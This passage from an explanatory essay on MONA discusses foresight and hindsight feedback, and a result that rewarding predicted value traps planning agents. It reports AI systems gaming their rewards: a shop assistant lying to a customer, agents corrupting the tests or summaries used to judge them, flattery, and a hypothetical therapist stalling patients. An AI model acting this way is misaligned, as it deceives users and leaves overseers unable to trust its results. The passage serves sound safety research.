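Consider again an action that brings +1 now and −10 after D steps. If the overseer thinks the harm has probability p and does not discount it, the approval is −10p and the agent receives

1 − 10p

so it learns to refuse when p is above 10%. The delay D does not appear in the formula. A harm thirty years away counts as much as one tomorrow, unless the overseer chooses to discount it.

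Approval can also account for harm that arrives after the episode ends. In the button game, an overseer who knows the rules would give pressing an approval of −10, and the agent would stop pressing. The agent doesn't have to work out which of its many actions caused the harm, because the overseer has already assigned the predicted harm to one of them. The overseer can also count a poisoned river downstream, even if no sensor measures it.

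All of this depends on the overseer's forecast. If the overseer has never thought of the harm, the action earns +1 and the agent will keep taking it. The agent learns nothing from the −10 even if it arrives before the episode ends, because it then counts towards the reward for a later step, when the agent can no longer prevent it. An ordinary learner with γ = 1 would eventually connect the −10 to the action that caused it. MONA therefore gives late harm less weight than ordinary training does when the harm happens often, arrives within the episode and was not foreseen by the overseers.

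The agent gives late harm the same weight as its overseer does, so a mistaken forecast by the overseer has the same effect as a missing one. An overseer in 1940 might well have approved of cigarettes. If the Canadian fisheries department had overseen an agent setting cod quotas in the 1980s, the agent's quotas would have reflected the department's overestimate of the stock.

### Forecasts or outcomes

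An agent can also make the forecast wrong. The shop assistant that falsely tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution earns its approval in one step, so MONA would reinforce the lie. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot prevent flattery and similar single-step hacks. They add that letting an agent argue for its action before the overseer judges it can make such hacks more likely.

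Liang and colleagues dealt with the lying shop assistant by having raters judge it after seeing a simulated outcome. Farquhar and colleagues discuss that work, but for future models with superhuman abilities they recommend keeping foresight feedback, because feedback on outcomes gives the agent a reason to learn multi-step hacks. They would use other methods against single-step deception, such as giving the overseer more help with checking.

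Each side has an experiment that supports it, but the two differ in what the agent could influence. The shop assistant controlled what the customer expected but could not change which televisions had 8K, so seeing the outcome corrected the rating. In the programming task the agent wrote the tests that later measured its success, and in the loan task its summary steered the frozen copy that made the decision. In both tasks the outcome itself was corrupted, so it would have misled a rater who waited to see it.

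Hindsight feedback is therefore needed when the overseer depends on the agent for the facts, as most people who ask a chat assistant for advice do. It works only if the outcome comes soon, the rater can see it, and the agent has little power over how it looks. Foresight feedback is enough when the overseer can forecast the outcome without relying on the agent, as with the agent that deleted a backup. It is also the better choice when a single bad outcome would be too harmful to allow.

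In the discussion under the blog post, one of the team suggests that the overseer of an agent using a computer should see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. The overseer could then catch simple mistakes without seeing where the whole plan ends up. The researchers consider simulation riskier. In their safety ranking of six ways to construct approval, letting the agent finish the task in a realistic simulator comes fifth, ahead only of using the real outcome. A perfect simulator would restore the incentives of ordinary reinforcement learning, though an imperfect one would at least give the agent no reason to exploit real-world features missing from the simulation.

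When the outcomes of the agent's own actions take decades to appear, they come too late to train it. The overseer can still use the outcomes of other people's earlier actions, as Doll and Hill did when they linked doctors' smoking to their deaths. A forecast based on those deaths doesn't depend on the agent's actions, so it seems compatible with MONA's rule.

Google's model of ads blindness, built from users' late responses, is a harder case. If developers kept refitting a predictor like that to the results of an agent's own actions, those results would affect the agent's reward again, though more slowly, and multi-step hacks might return. It would be safer to use outcomes to check which overseers forecast well, without using them to reward the agent.

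### Collecting the prediction and never reaching the goal

Approval rewards an agent now for value that the overseer expects later. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that rewarding predicted value can go badly wrong if the agent plans ahead.

The example has three states, here called the waiting room, the doorstep and the goal. In the waiting room the agent earns nothing, and each attempt to move on takes it to the doorstep with a small probability ε. On the doorstep it receives a reward of −1 per step and can either stay or move to the goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the waiting room.

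Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the waiting room, one on the doorstep and one at the goal. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. An agent that stops on the doorstep earns −1 per step, which is the worst possible result.

The predicted value of a state is the future reward it leads to, minus the 0.97 per step that the agent would earn on average anyway. Measured from the waiting room, the doorstep is worth −1 + 100 − 2 × 0.97 = 97.1, and the goal is worth 100 − 0.97 = 99.0. The doorstep is worth nearly as much as the goal because the goal is one step away. Now suppose that training pays the agent these predictions, in whole or in part, as if they were rewards:

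| What the agent is paid per step | Always moving on | Staying on the doorstep |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.97 | −1 |
| Predicted value | 1.92 | 97.1 |
| 95% true reward, 5% predicted value | 1.02 | 3.90 |

A planner rewarded with predicted value stays on the doorstep forever, because there it can keep collecting the predicted value of a goal it never reaches. With these numbers, this happens once predicted value makes up slightly more than 2% of its reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example any fixed share, however small, has the same effect if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to get back to.

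Developers can introduce this error without meaning to. Someone who dislikes vegetables may still choose them over ice cream to be healthy. A standard method of learning rewards from people's choices would treat this choice as a sign that they enjoy vegetables more. Marklund and colleagues show that when people compare single steps by the future they expect to follow, this method learns the predicted value instead of the reward. They also cite an experiment with the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there, although it still needed to fetch a key.

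One hypothetical example is an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder, who often begin treatment by resisting an urge for a minute or so, then for longer. If the therapist's reward includes credit for the promise shown by those first short attempts, and cured patients leave, it may get the most reward by repeating the first exercise indefinitely.

MONA also uses predictions as reward, but its agent doesn't add them up. Suppose the overseer's approval equals the predicted value of the state an action leads to. On the doorstep, the agent compares 99.0 for moving with 97.1 for staying, and moves. In the waiting room, trying to move on is worth 0.97 on average and staying is worth 0, so it tries to move on. The one-step agent reaches the goal as often as possible, using the same predictions that trapped the planner. This agrees with a theorem in the MONA paper that one-step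 optimisation finds the best plan if the approval exactly equals the value of what comes next under that plan.

However, the margin on the doorstep is only about 2 points in 99, so an overseer who rated an agent slightly too highly for almost succeeding would keep it there.

A slightly longer horizon can bring the problem back even with exact predictions. Suppose the agent adds up its rewards and approvals over the next three steps. On the doorstep, moving at once yields about 199, while staying for one step and then moving yields about 294, because the agent collects an extra prediction. It faces the same choice on the next step, so it delays again. The grid experiments with longer horizons also added approval at every step. Farquhar and colleagues' general formula for longer horizons avoids this problem by counting approval once, at the end of the period.

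Another remedy is to reward the agent for changes in the prediction, as RUDDER does, on top of the true reward. An agent that stays on the doorstep then gets no extra reward, because the prediction doesn't change, and loses 1 per step. Over a full trip to the goal and back, the rises and falls in the prediction cancel out. A planner would again choose the goal. But it would still be optimising over a long horizon, so it could also learn the kind of multi-step hack that MONA is designed to prevent.
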